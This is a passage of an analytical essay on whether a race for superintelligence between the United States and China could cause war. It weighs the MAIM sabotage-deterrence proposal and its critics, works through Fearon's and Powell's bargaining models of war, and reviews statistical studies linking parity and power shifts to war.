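- *Each state can damage the other's projects.* Hendrycks and Khoja think this is true now. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a few fragile supply chains provide the best chips. The original proposal would also put data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.
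- *Each state knows roughly what would provoke an attack.* A fully automated research program is the clearest case. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold.

The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that introduced MAIM to the public, draws a comparison with the years after 1945, when the American nuclear monopoly gave way to a tense but stable standoff.

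But under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, before the rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Much of it would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since training a model does not mean an attack is imminent. The comparison with Iran also leaves out that Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has hundreds.

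MAIM differs just as much from the balance Wright and Mearsheimer had in mind. In that balance, two states restrain each other because they are about equally strong. Under MAIM, a state with a fifth of its rival's computing power could still restrain the rival if it could reliably disrupt the rival's data centers, so even Russia could take part. MAIM requires states to be roughly equal in their ability to do damage and to leave their own projects exposed.

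The large American lead that Anthropic wants would therefore be hard to reach under MAIM. If the United States came close to such a lead, Beijing might see this as the bid for dominance that justifies sabotage, especially if American leaders said openly that they meant to use the lead to set the rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because it would lead both countries to slow down.

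### Would the threat deter anyone?

Within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They question whether a state would give up its project to avoid sabotage. The state seems to have nothing to lose by continuing, because it loses the project if it stops or if the sabotage works, but gets superintelligence if the sabotage fails.

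Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. It might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored warnings and offers to negotiate, other states would learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would persist once it foresaw these consequences.

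This is a good argument that MAIM can slow a rival down, but a weaker argument that it can deter one. To be deterred, the rival must stand to lose more than the project itself. Threats against other targets, at the top of the escalation ladder, would meet that condition, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to reach AGI would gain a nearly permanent advantage and the loser would be finished, so each will race even if it thinks the technology might destroy them both. The article calls this situation the "suicide region". On this view, deterrence fails because each government fears defeat more than a shared risk of catastrophe.

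The more a government stands to gain, the smaller the chance of success it needs to make trying worthwhile. Suppose that, compared with not trying, success would leave it 100 units better off and being stopped would leave it 10 units worse off. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 9 percent. If success is worth 1,000 units, a 1 percent chance is enough. In the case that Rehman and his colleagues describe, being stopped leaves the government no worse off than not trying, so any chance of success is enough.

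But a larger prize for the winner means a larger loss for everyone else. If defeat would be fatal, the government that is behind has a strong reason to make sabotage work, and the leading government should expect it to try very hard. The Lowy Institute's argument leaves this out because its two countries can only race or lose, whereas under MAIM each can also try to stop the other from winning. With a prize this large, that would be enough only if sabotage worked almost every time.

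The threat of sabotage may not be very reliable. Mazarr argued in February 2026 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja had earlier pointed to easier methods of attack, through weak security and the chip supply chain. An attacker might also need only to delay one project, which is easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. But interrupting the supply of chips does little about the chips a rival already has, and a frontier developer under threat would presumably spread its work across more sites.

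It would also improve its defenses. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile attacks would be the only remaining threat, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. That would be difficult for companies that also need to keep out criminals and terrorists. A company could in principle guard its model closely and leave its power lines exposed, but few governments would be comfortable telling it to.

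### Seeing the threshold in time

Even reliable sabotage is useful only if a government knows when to use it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states have more difficulty observing each other's progress than the paper proposing MAIM acknowledges. Satellites can find a large data center and estimate its electricity use, but they can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers, or whether people still direct the research.

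The RAND researchers thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so anxiously that it would misread what it saw. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival might notice too late to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that thresholds need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. If a state misunderstands a threshold and crosses it, a rival can signal this with an early, minor act of sabotage.

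The comparison with the power grid is the weakest of these answers. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and a rival can avoid crossing the line by leaving the grid alone. But an AI company moves toward full automation gradually, as part of its normal business, and might cross the line before anyone in its own government noticed.

Their view of sabotage as a message is also in some tension with their reply to Wildeford and Delaney, elsewhere in the same essay, that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack. This is true if the aim is only to wreck a training run, but a warning works only if its target knows that it is a warning and who sent it. A run that fails because of a secret attack looks much like one that fails because of a bug. With only two leading AI powers, the victim would probably suspect the other one, perhaps sometimes wrongly.

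Their most important reply is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to attack them anyway, they argue, so an agreed ladder of responses is safer than improvisation. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive". They say the bid for total dominance is coercive, whereas the threat of sabotage is an attempt "to maintain some balance of power".

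They are right that poor information would be dangerous in any race, but this does not show that MAIM reduces the danger. Whether it does depends on what governments would do without it, and a race with no rules is only one possibility.

### Restraint in place of threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes another possible plan, called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would invest in gathering intelligence on the other's progress and keep up its own research so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, each would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and protecting its data centers, improving its cybersecurity and preparing society to keep working through disruptions.

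Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. In his account, peace rested on each superpower's secure second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. This made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM would have each side constantly ready to make one. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered this kind of objection in September 2025. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement for the years until states can set up something easier to verify, and don't think it has to meet the standards of nuclear retaliation.

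Mazarr's plan is in some ways closer than MAIM is to Mearsheimer's idea of a balance. Under it, both countries would stay strong and close in ability, and neither could expect an attack to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes something similar, with a more resilient AI industry as its main element. Mueller also co-wrote the 2025 critique with two others.

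The promise of restraint is the plan's weak point, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt to development without a way to detect and stop cheating, and the same doubt applies to a promise not to attack. A country that believed its rival was weeks from dominating it would probably break such a promise. The protective measures could also alarm the other side, since a government preparing a bid for superintelligence would disperse and harden its data centers too.

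Mazarr expects that there will never be an occasion to break the promise. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that its benefits will take years to appear because people will still have to test discoveries and build factories. He therefore sees no single moment when one country could impose its will on the other. He adds that, when he wrote, neither government seemed to expect such a moment.

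Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the opposite, a short period in which automated research puts one country far ahead of the rest. If they are right, resilience against hackers and sabotage might not help much against a rival with several years' worth of new weapons. If Mazarr is right, threatening to attack data centers would risk war to prevent something that was not going to happen.

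## The case that the speed of change matters more than the balance

Power-transition and balance-of-power theorists both focus mainly on which state is ahead. A third group of scholars, who treat war as a failed negotiation, focus more on how quickly the balance of power is changing. They argue that two states can live in peace under almost any balance, provided the terms of the peace reflect it. Peace is harder to keep when the balance is about to change, because the declining state cannot trust the rising one to keep today's bargain once it is stronger.

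War is expensive, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree.

His example is two states arguing over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. On average, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. If one state instead has an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth $60 to it and nothing to its rival, and both should prefer any split that gives the stronger state between $61 and $99. The balance of power changes the terms of the settlement, but the range of possible settlements is $40 wide in both cases, because fighting would cost the two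 states $40 in total. On this reasoning, neither parity nor preponderance can explain a war by itself.

Some prizes, such as Taiwan, look impossible to split. Fearon thought that most disputes involve several issues, so states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell goes further and argues that a bargain exists even when the prize can't be divided. If a war would give one state the prize with a probability of 60 percent, both states would do better to hold a lottery at the same odds and avoid the war. No government would settle Taiwan's future that way, partly because the loser would probably refuse to honor the result, so neither side could rely on the agreement.

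### Why rational states still fight

Fearon finds two explanations of war convincing. One is that governments keep secrets about their strength and resolve, and have reason to lie about both. Exaggerating may get a government better terms, while hiding its strength may make a war easier to win.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. He had better intelligence than the Russians, and Japanese leaders knew how much their army had improved over the previous decade. If Russia had known this too, it might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians would not have taken Japan's word for the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them stop it.

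A government with a powerful unreleased AI model could be in Japan's position. If the model had found a way into a rival's military networks, the government could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which the rival would then fix.

Fearon's other explanation, which he calls a commitment problem, would apply even if each government knew everything the other knew. A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. In 1914, German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected it to keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have meant little because a stronger Russia could have broken it and Austria would have had to give way. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later,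 even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. He doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

Governments can make war less likely by learning more about each other if the problem is secrecy, but learning more may not help if the problem is commitment. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it became more certain, it concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Similarly, inspections that showed Beijing how fast American laboratories were pulling ahead might clear up a misunderstanding, or they might confirm its worst fear.

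An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence. It concludes that the race would create a significant risk of war before either country achieves superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but most of the wars it describes would be preventive.

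### When power and benefits diverge

Powell's 1996 model, whose result supports neither of the older schools, is about secrecy. The two states agree on who would probably win a war, but neither knows how much the other would mind fighting one. (If both knew, the satisfied state would always offer just enough to avoid war.)

Let the disputed benefits be worth 1 in total, p be state 1's chance of winning a war, and q be the share of the benefits it already holds. Suppose p is larger than q, so only state 1 might gain by fighting. Powell's result then follows in four steps.

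1. State 2 offers state 1 a share x. State 1 attacks if it expects more from war, which means that p minus its cost of fighting is greater than x.
2. State 2 doesn't know that cost. In Powell's example, it thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the chance that an offer of x leads to an attack is p − x.
3. A larger offer makes war less likely but leaves state 2 with less if state 1 accepts. The best compromise is an offer of p − (1 − c)/2, where c is state 2's own cost of fighting. If this is less than q, which state 1 already has, state 2 offers nothing new and runs a risk of p − q.
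4. An outsider doesn't know c either and has to average over its possible values. The probability of war comes out at |p − q| − |p − q|² for gaps of up to one half, and at 1/4 for anything larger.

The squared term appears because a state that would suffer heavily in a war makes a concession, which lowers the risk. The formula is the same when state 2 is the dissatisfied one.

| Situation | State 1's share of benefits (q) | State 1's chance of winning (p) | Probability of war |
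|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, unequal benefits | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.14 |
| Equal power, equal benefits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unequal power, equal benefits | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Unequal power, benefits to match | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Either parity or preponderance can therefore be safe. Organski had in mind a challenger that has drawn level while the old leader still holds most of the benefits, and balance-of-power theorists had in mind a state that has become much stronger than its share of the benefits reflects. Both were right that their own case is dangerous, but wrong to treat it as the general one. Powell suggests that statistical studies of parity and war may disagree because few of them take account of how states had divided the benefits.

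The probabilities themselves mean little. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average war costs each state half of everything in dispute, and a different spread would change the ceiling of 1/4. Powell proves that, for any spread of costs, war is least likely when p equals q, provided neither government likes risk for its own sake. The result also depends on how the two states bargain. Powell notes that Fearon had found no link between the balance of power and war in a model where one state seizes what it wants and the other must decide whether to fight to get it back. A sudden Chinese seizure of an outlying Taiwanese island would look more like Fearon's model than Powell's.

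The largest limitation of Powell's model for studying a power transition is that p, the distribution of power, never changes. Powell said in 1996 that he would have to leave shifting power to later work.

### When power shifts quickly

In the simplest case in Powell's 2006 article, state 1 is rising and neither state has private information. State 1's chance of winning a war is p today and will be p + D from the next period on. A period is the time it takes to strike a new bargain. War permanently destroys a fraction d of all the benefits, and the winner keeps the rest.

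If state 2 fights now, it can expect a share of (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the most state 1 can offer is everything this period. But from the next period on, state 1 could get (p + D)(1 − d) by fighting, so its promise to accept less would not be credible. State 2 would then get at most 1 − (p + D)(1 − d) in each later period.

A patient state gives little weight to a single good period compared with all those that follow. It therefore fights if

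(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + D)(1 − d),

which simplifies to D(1 − d) > d, or D > d/(1 − d).

This is a special case of a more general rule. The *bargaining surplus* is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. It exists only because war is wasteful, and here it equals d. War follows when power shifts by more than this surplus in one period, because the rising state then has too little to offer.

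The starting balance, p, no longer appears in the formula. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning and one with a 60 percent chance would alarm their rivals equally if each were about to gain 30 percentage points. This result is the clearest support for the view that the speed of change matters more than the balance.

| Fraction that war destroys (d) | Shift needed for war (D) | Starting from parity, the rising state's chance of winning must go from 50 percent to |
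|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.053 | more than 55.3 percent |
| 0.2 | more than 0.25 | more than 75 percent |
| 0.5 | more than 1 | impossible |

The starting balance still matters in one way, because it limits how far power can shift. A state at exact parity can gain at most 50 percentage points, since its chance of winning cannot exceed 100 percent. The shift required for war is d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy, and it reaches one half when d is one third. So if war would destroy a third or more of the stakes, no shift from parity is large enough to cause war. A state that starts with a 20 percent chance of winning has more room to rise, so a rival might fight to stop it even if war would destroy 40 percent of the stakes. By this measure, parity is slightly safer than a situation in which a weak state could suddenly become dominant.

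The threshold also depends on how long the damage lasts. Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss. A patient state gives that loss little weight against an endless stream of benefits, so in his version almost any lasting decline justifies war. In Powell's version the damage is permanent, so it matters even to a patient state. Real wars fall somewhere in between. West Germany and Japan were richer by the 1960s than before the Second World War, but the deaths were a permanent loss. A government that expected to rebuild within a decade would be easier to provoke than the table suggests.

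An advantage to striking first can create a related danger even if neither country is growing faster. Suppose that striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning, and letting its rival strike first subtracts f. If a state waits and its rival attacks, its chance of winning is 2f lower than if it had struck first. Powell shows that this has the same effect as a shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, peace breaks down when 2f is above 0.25. For two equal states, that means the attacker wins more than 62.5 percent of the time.

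Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders believed strongly in that advantage, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. AI could be more dangerous because the weapons would be new. If both countries discovered in the same month that they could disable each other's command systems, having equal power would not protect them.

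The other danger comes from concessions that make the recipient stronger. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the two went to war. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, since a country can use them to become stronger. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war if a state can make them in small steps. Washington can sell chips a few thousand at a time, but control of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is much harder to transfer gradually.

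### Two takeoffs in step, or one that breaks away

Applying the formula to AI requires converting growth in power into a chance of winning. A simple assumption is that each state's chance equals its share of the two states' combined power. If AI multiplies both countries' power by the same factor, those shares do not change, so D is zero. AI takeoffs in which both countries' power grows at the same rate therefore do not create a commitment problem, however fast they are.

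Suppose the two countries start with equal power, and one becomes ten times as powerful while the other only doubles. The faster country's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 83 percent (10 divided by 12), so D is about 0.33. If this happens before the two can renegotiate, the slower country has reason to fight any war that would destroy less than a quarter of what is at stake. These numbers are only an illustration, and whether a lead of a few months in AI could produce such a gap in national power is a separate question.

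The slower country has a reason to fight before the shift, but even if it doesn't attack, the faster country has a reason to fight afterward. If the two had shared the benefits equally, the faster country would now have half of them but an 83 percent chance of winning a war for more. In Powell's 1996 example, that gap gives a 22 percent probability of war.

Organski's rising state was always the challenger, but in Powell's model an established leader that suddenly pulls further ahead is also rising. This is a problem for Anthropic's proposal to widen the American lead. A large lead might deter China once China had adjusted to it. While the lead was growing, however, China would be the declining state in Powell's model and would have a reason to act before the gap became large.

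Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a share of the peaceful benefits is meant to address this. It would bring the benefits back into line with power, as the 1996 model implies they should be. The difficulty, as the 2006 model shows, is that the United States would be making the offer just as it became strong enough to withdraw it. Unless the United States found a way to commit itself to keeping the offer, Beijing would have little reason to believe it.

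Keeping pace with a rival may also be expensive. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state can deter its rival but gets tired of paying for it. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to stay ready for nuclear war indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Suppose a state holds half of what is at stake and has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of it. If the total is worth 1, fighting is worth 0.4 to the state, and peace is worth 0.5 minus whatever it spends on keeping up. It does better to fight once that spending passes a tenth of the total. Eisenhower never started such a war, but two countries that each had to put a large part of their economies into AI just to stay level might face the same temptation.

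Powell's formula is harder to apply to sabotage. In his model, a state that fights and wins keeps the benefits forever, whereas a state that ruins its rival's training run may gain only a few months before the rival tries again and the shift in power happens anyway. The formula has no way to account for this smaller gain, so using it to predict sabotage goes beyond the model. Because cyberattacks cost much less than war, d would be very small, and the formula would imply that even a slight shift in power would provoke one.

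At the other extreme, all-out war between the United States and China would destroy far more than a third of what either values as long as both can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so no shift from parity would make it worthwhile. The worrying attacks are those in between, where the attacker's losses would be small enough to make attacking tempting and the attack could still hold a rival back permanently. Better AI might make more of these attacks possible.

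### Slow shifts can also be dangerous

The political scientist Colin Krainin argued in 2017 that slow shifts in power can also cause preventive wars if they last long enough. Powell's rule can seem to imply that slow transitions are always safe because it concerns shifts within a single period.

A declining state can look further ahead than the next period. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will climb from 30 percent to 70 percent, and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, which puts the threshold for fighting at 25 percentage points. If the climb takes one year, the declining state has reason to fight. If it takes ten years, at four points a year, no single year's change comes close to the threshold. But the declining state can also compare its position today with its position in ten years, by discounting the rival's future 70 percent for the wait and subtracting the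 present 30 percent.

The answer depends on how much its leaders care about the future. If they discount it by 1 percent a year, the 70 percent shrinks to about 63, the difference is 0.33, and peace breaks down. If they discount it by 5 percent a year, the 70 percent shrinks to about 42, the difference is only 0.12, and ten years of concessions are enough to keep the peace. For perfectly patient leaders, only the total shift matters, not whether it takes one year or thirty.

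In these models, speed matters only because leaders are impatient, as most probably are. An American president has at most eight years in office, and few politicians anywhere would start a major war to improve their country's position three decades later. Almost any leader would consider the effects of a shift that takes a year or two, but most would not look far enough ahead to consider one that takes 20. A slow shift also gives governments time to build trust, sign treaties or replace a belligerent leader, which the models leave out.

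### Would a war solve the problem?

Secrets and shifts in power are much more common than wars. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. So the formulas can at best show when war becomes more likely.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, raise a more specific objection. If a state goes to war because it can't trust its rival's promises, the war should leave it with less need to trust them, as total victory would. But in 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, the two sides chose to settle before either had won totally, while both could still fight. Either the commitment problem remained at the end of those wars, in which case it is hard to see how it could have caused them, or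 something in the fighting must have removed it.

Their own explanation is that fighting uses up the resources that made an attack attractive. They model war as a series of destructive battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. A state that attacks while its rival expects peace gains a temporary advantage. The rival can try to deter this by threatening a long war, but the threat is hard to believe because both states would want to settle as soon as they could. A large and sudden shift in power therefore leads to war only if the states are also unable to threaten each other with enough punishment to prevent it.

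Fighting changes this. Suppose each battle has a 30 percent chance of making one side collapse, and a side caught off guard bears all of that risk. In the simplest version of the model, the two sides are certain to fight if their combined resources, including the prize, are enough for 12 battles or more. Once fighting has reduced those resources to enough for only 11, there is less to win by a surprise attack, and two sides with similar staying power can make peace. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the start.

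A war over AI might end in a similar way. If it wrecked the most advanced chip factories, neither country could pull ahead quickly, and both might find it easier to settle. But the two governments would still have their best models and the researchers who built them. Once new factories opened, the same shift in power could begin again.

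## Does the historical record link parity to war?

Organski proposed his theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it statistically in *The War Ledger* (1980). They divided the years from 1860 onward into periods of about 20 years, paired the world's strongest countries in each period, and noted which pairs fought a major war. They measured power by total economic output.

| Balance within the pair | Cases | Wars |
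|---|---|---|
| One state clearly ahead | 4 | 0 |
| Rough parity, neither overtakes the other | 6 | 0 |
| Rough parity, one overtakes the other | 10 | 5 |

Five of the 10 overtakings led to war, and none of the other 10 cases did. If the five wars were distributed at random among the 20 cases, the chance that all of them would be overtakings is only 1.6 percent (252 of the 15,504 ways to pick five cases out of 20). Taken at face value, the table is good evidence that overtaking raises the risk of war.

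Organski and Kugler's 20 cases are poor evidence that parity makes war more likely. Sixteen of them involved parity, so if the five wars had been distributed at random, all five would have fallen in parity cases 28 percent of the time. Only four cases involved preponderance, and the absence of war in those could easily be luck. The six cases of parity without overtaking were also peaceful, which is what balance-of-power theory predicts.

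The 1.6 percent figure makes even the case against overtaking look stronger than it is, because it treats the five cases as separate events when several belong to the same wars. In August 1914, Britain entered the war within days of Germany's declarations against Russia and France, so those pairs hardly went to war independently. The chance of a coincidence rises to about 11 percent if the five cases amount to three separate outbreaks, and to 24 percent if they amount to two.

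The table also makes preponderance look safer than it has been, because Organski and Kugler counted only the largest wars. The United States and the People's Republic of China have fought each other once, in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when the American economy was about six times the size of China's.

### Studies with more cases

In 1988 Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama studied pairs drawn from all the great powers, rather than only the top few that Organski and Kugler had used, and measured power with a broader index. They too found that overtaking made war more likely.

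In studies from the early 1990s, Woosang Kim counted the help a state could expect from its allies as part of its power. He examined great powers since 1815, then extended the analysis back to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, long before industrialization. In both periods, war was more likely when the two sides were about equal, counting their allies. This supports Organski's claim that parity makes war more likely, but not his account of what causes parity, because on Kim's measure a state can reach parity overnight by signing a treaty.

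In a 1996 study, Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner used military spending to measure dissatisfaction, Organski's other condition for war. They counted a challenger as dissatisfied if it was arming unusually fast and faster than the dominant state. Wars were more common when the two states were near parity and when the challenger was arming in this way, both among the great powers and among the countries of South America. But governments also arm because they already expect a war, so the spending may reflect that expectation more than dissatisfaction.

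In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Lemke applied power-transition theory to local hierarchies, such as the one among Argentina, Chile and their neighbors. He grouped countries by whether their armies could reach each other. The combination of parity and dissatisfaction was associated with more war in South America, the Middle East and the Far East, and much less clearly in Africa. These cases are useful because they don't come from the same few European wars. They are an imperfect guide to the United States and China, though, because local powers always had stronger countries above them that could intervene.

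Other researchers studied which disputes escalated after they had broken out. Siverson and Tennefoss, in *Power, Alliance, and the Escalation of International Conflict, 1815-1965*, examined 256 conflicts and found that equality restrained escalation, provided that a weak state had a great power as an ally. They counted a conflict as escalated if both sides took military action, which is well short of war. William Moul counted only escalation to war, in serious disputes among the European great powers from 1815 to 1939, and found that equality made it more likely. Two studies that Powell cites, one by Zeev Maoz and one by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, found no significant relationship between the balance of power and war.

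Studies of escalation can also miss part of the danger because they don't measure how often disputes begin. Equals might quarrel more often but handle each quarrel more carefully. Suppose that in 1,000 years of relations, equal pairs have ten disputes and one in ten becomes a war, while unequal pairs have three disputes and one in five does. A researcher who looked only at the disputes would call equality safer, but the equal pairs would fight one war on average and the unequal pairs 0.6.

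### One set of data, two answers

*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, shows how fragile these results are by analyzing pairs of countries in two ways. The data run from 1816 to 2014 and cover confrontations in which one state threatened or used force, most of which were not wars. The first analysis treats each pair as two cases, A against B and B against A, and estimates which country starts a confrontation. The stronger country is more likely to start one, which the chapter takes as support for balance-of-power theory. The second analysis treats each pair as a single case and estimates whether the two countries clash at all. Unequal pairs are less likely to clash, which supports power-transition theory.

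The two results are compatible, although the chapter leaves the apparent contradiction unexplained. In the first analysis, a country with ten times its rival's power has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than if the two were equal, while the weaker country's odds are about 18 percent lower. These changes nearly cancel out, so the total risk for the pair is only about 2 percent higher than for two equals. The first analysis is therefore evidence about who starts confrontations, but almost none about whether equals have more of them. Only the second analysis bears on parity, and it supports Organski.

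It does not favor him by much. In both versions, the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the chance of a clash. Other factors matter far more. In the first version, being neighbors multiplies the odds by about 23, and having a great power in the pair triples them. However, most pairs of countries, such as Paraguay and Laos, have nothing to fight over at any balance of power, so an average across all pairs could hide a larger effect among great-power rivals. There are too few of those rivals to estimate that effect well.

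### Pairs of states and whole systems

Some of the best-known studies look at groups of states rather than pairs. A 1972 study by J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey covered the great powers as a group from 1820 to 1965. Every five years they measured how unequally power was spread within the group, then counted the nation-months of war over the next five years (four countries fighting for ten months make 40). In the nineteenth century the great powers fought less when power was spread evenly, but in the twentieth they fought less when it was concentrated.

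Each century supplied only about 15 data points, and the two world wars dominate the second set. But the larger problem, for anyone who wants to apply the study to two rivals, is the index itself. It takes the standard deviation of the powers' shares and divides it by the largest value possible, so it runs from zero (all equal) to one (a single state has everything). Consider two worlds with five great powers each:

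- One state has 50 percent of the group's power, and the other four have 12.5 percent each. The index is 0.38.
- Two states have 38 percent each, and the other three have 8 percent each. The index is 0.37.

The concentration index can give the same score to a world with one preponderant state and a world with two leaders at exact parity. The twentieth-century result is therefore as consistent with Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories as with Organski's. Many of the years of high concentration fell in the Cold War, when two rivals were far more powerful than all other states.

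The answer can also depend on whether a study counts wars or nation-months of war. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* compares periods between 1815 and 1965 when the two strongest powers held more than half of the great powers' capabilities with periods when they held less. Power was spread more widely about 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the wars involving great powers began in those periods, so wars were no more frequent then, but they were much larger. Three-quarters of the wars that began when power was spread out were big ones, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began when two states dominated.

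Wayman also measured how far alliances had hardened into two blocs, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between this and the concentration of power. In the twentieth century, a shift toward looser alliances was followed by less war. He warns against reading this as cause and effect, because governments choose allies partly based on whether they expect to fight.

For the same group of powers, Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that war was most common at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both high and low levels. This only loosely resembles the suggestion that a moderate lead is the most dangerous, because Mansfield too measured the whole group. He also found that the number of great powers and the inequality among them both matter, and that the effect of each depends on the other.

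A result about the great powers as a group therefore does not necessarily hold for any pair of them. If China caught up with the United States while Russia, India and the European powers fell further behind, the two countries would move toward parity while power became more concentrated in the system as a whole.

### Newer studies

Since 2000, several of the better studies have moved away from parity toward the conditions that bargaining theorists emphasize. In 2008, William Reed and three colleagues tested Powell's suggestion that war depends on the mismatch between a country's power and the benefits it gets from the international order. No data set records those benefits, so they estimated them indirectly, and they found that conflict was more likely where power and benefits diverged. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) estimated the shifts in power that leaders could have foreseen, and found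 that war was more likely when a large shift lay ahead. This is the most direct statistical support for the view that the speed of a power shift matters more than the balance of power. Its weakness is that the estimates come from a formula fitted decades later, which may not match what leaders believed.

*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* examines the claim that equal states are careful because either might lose. It argues that states tend to be prudent when the outcome of a war is uncertain, but that the balance of power is a poor measure of that uncertainty. Two equal armies behind good fortifications might both be sure of a stalemate, while the outcome of a war between unequal armies could depend on an untested weapon. Prudence also requires leaders to recognize the uncertainty, and in 1904 Russia's leaders recognized almost none of the considerable uncertainty they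 faced.

### The Thucydides Trap

The most famous statistic in this debate comes from a source outside these studies, *Destined for War* (2017) by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The book lists 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Allison called the danger the Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian's judgment that Sparta's fear of a growing Athens made their war inevitable. He thinks the United States and China can avoid war, but considers it more likely than most people realize.

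Allison's 75 percent rate of war (12 of 16 cases) can't show whether shifts in power raise the risk of war, because he has no comparison cases in which power was not shifting. European great powers were fighting each other in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so a random pair of rivals from that time would have had a good chance of going to war whether or not their relative power was changing.

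Critics also object to how Allison chose and described his cases. He counts Japan as a rising power, but in 1941 its economy was about a fifth the size of America's. Japan threatened the American position in Asia but was not close to overtaking the United States. He also counts the Second World War twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. Joseph Nye argued that the First World War arose partly from Germany's fear of a rising Russia, not only from Britain's response to a rising Germany. If so, the case fits Fearon's commitment problem better than it fits Allison's account of Britain.

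All 12 wars came from the 14 cases before 1945. The two later cases, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe since reunification, did not lead to war. Two cases are far too few to show that the world has changed, but they are the only ones in which the leading states had nuclear weapons.

### Who counts as equal

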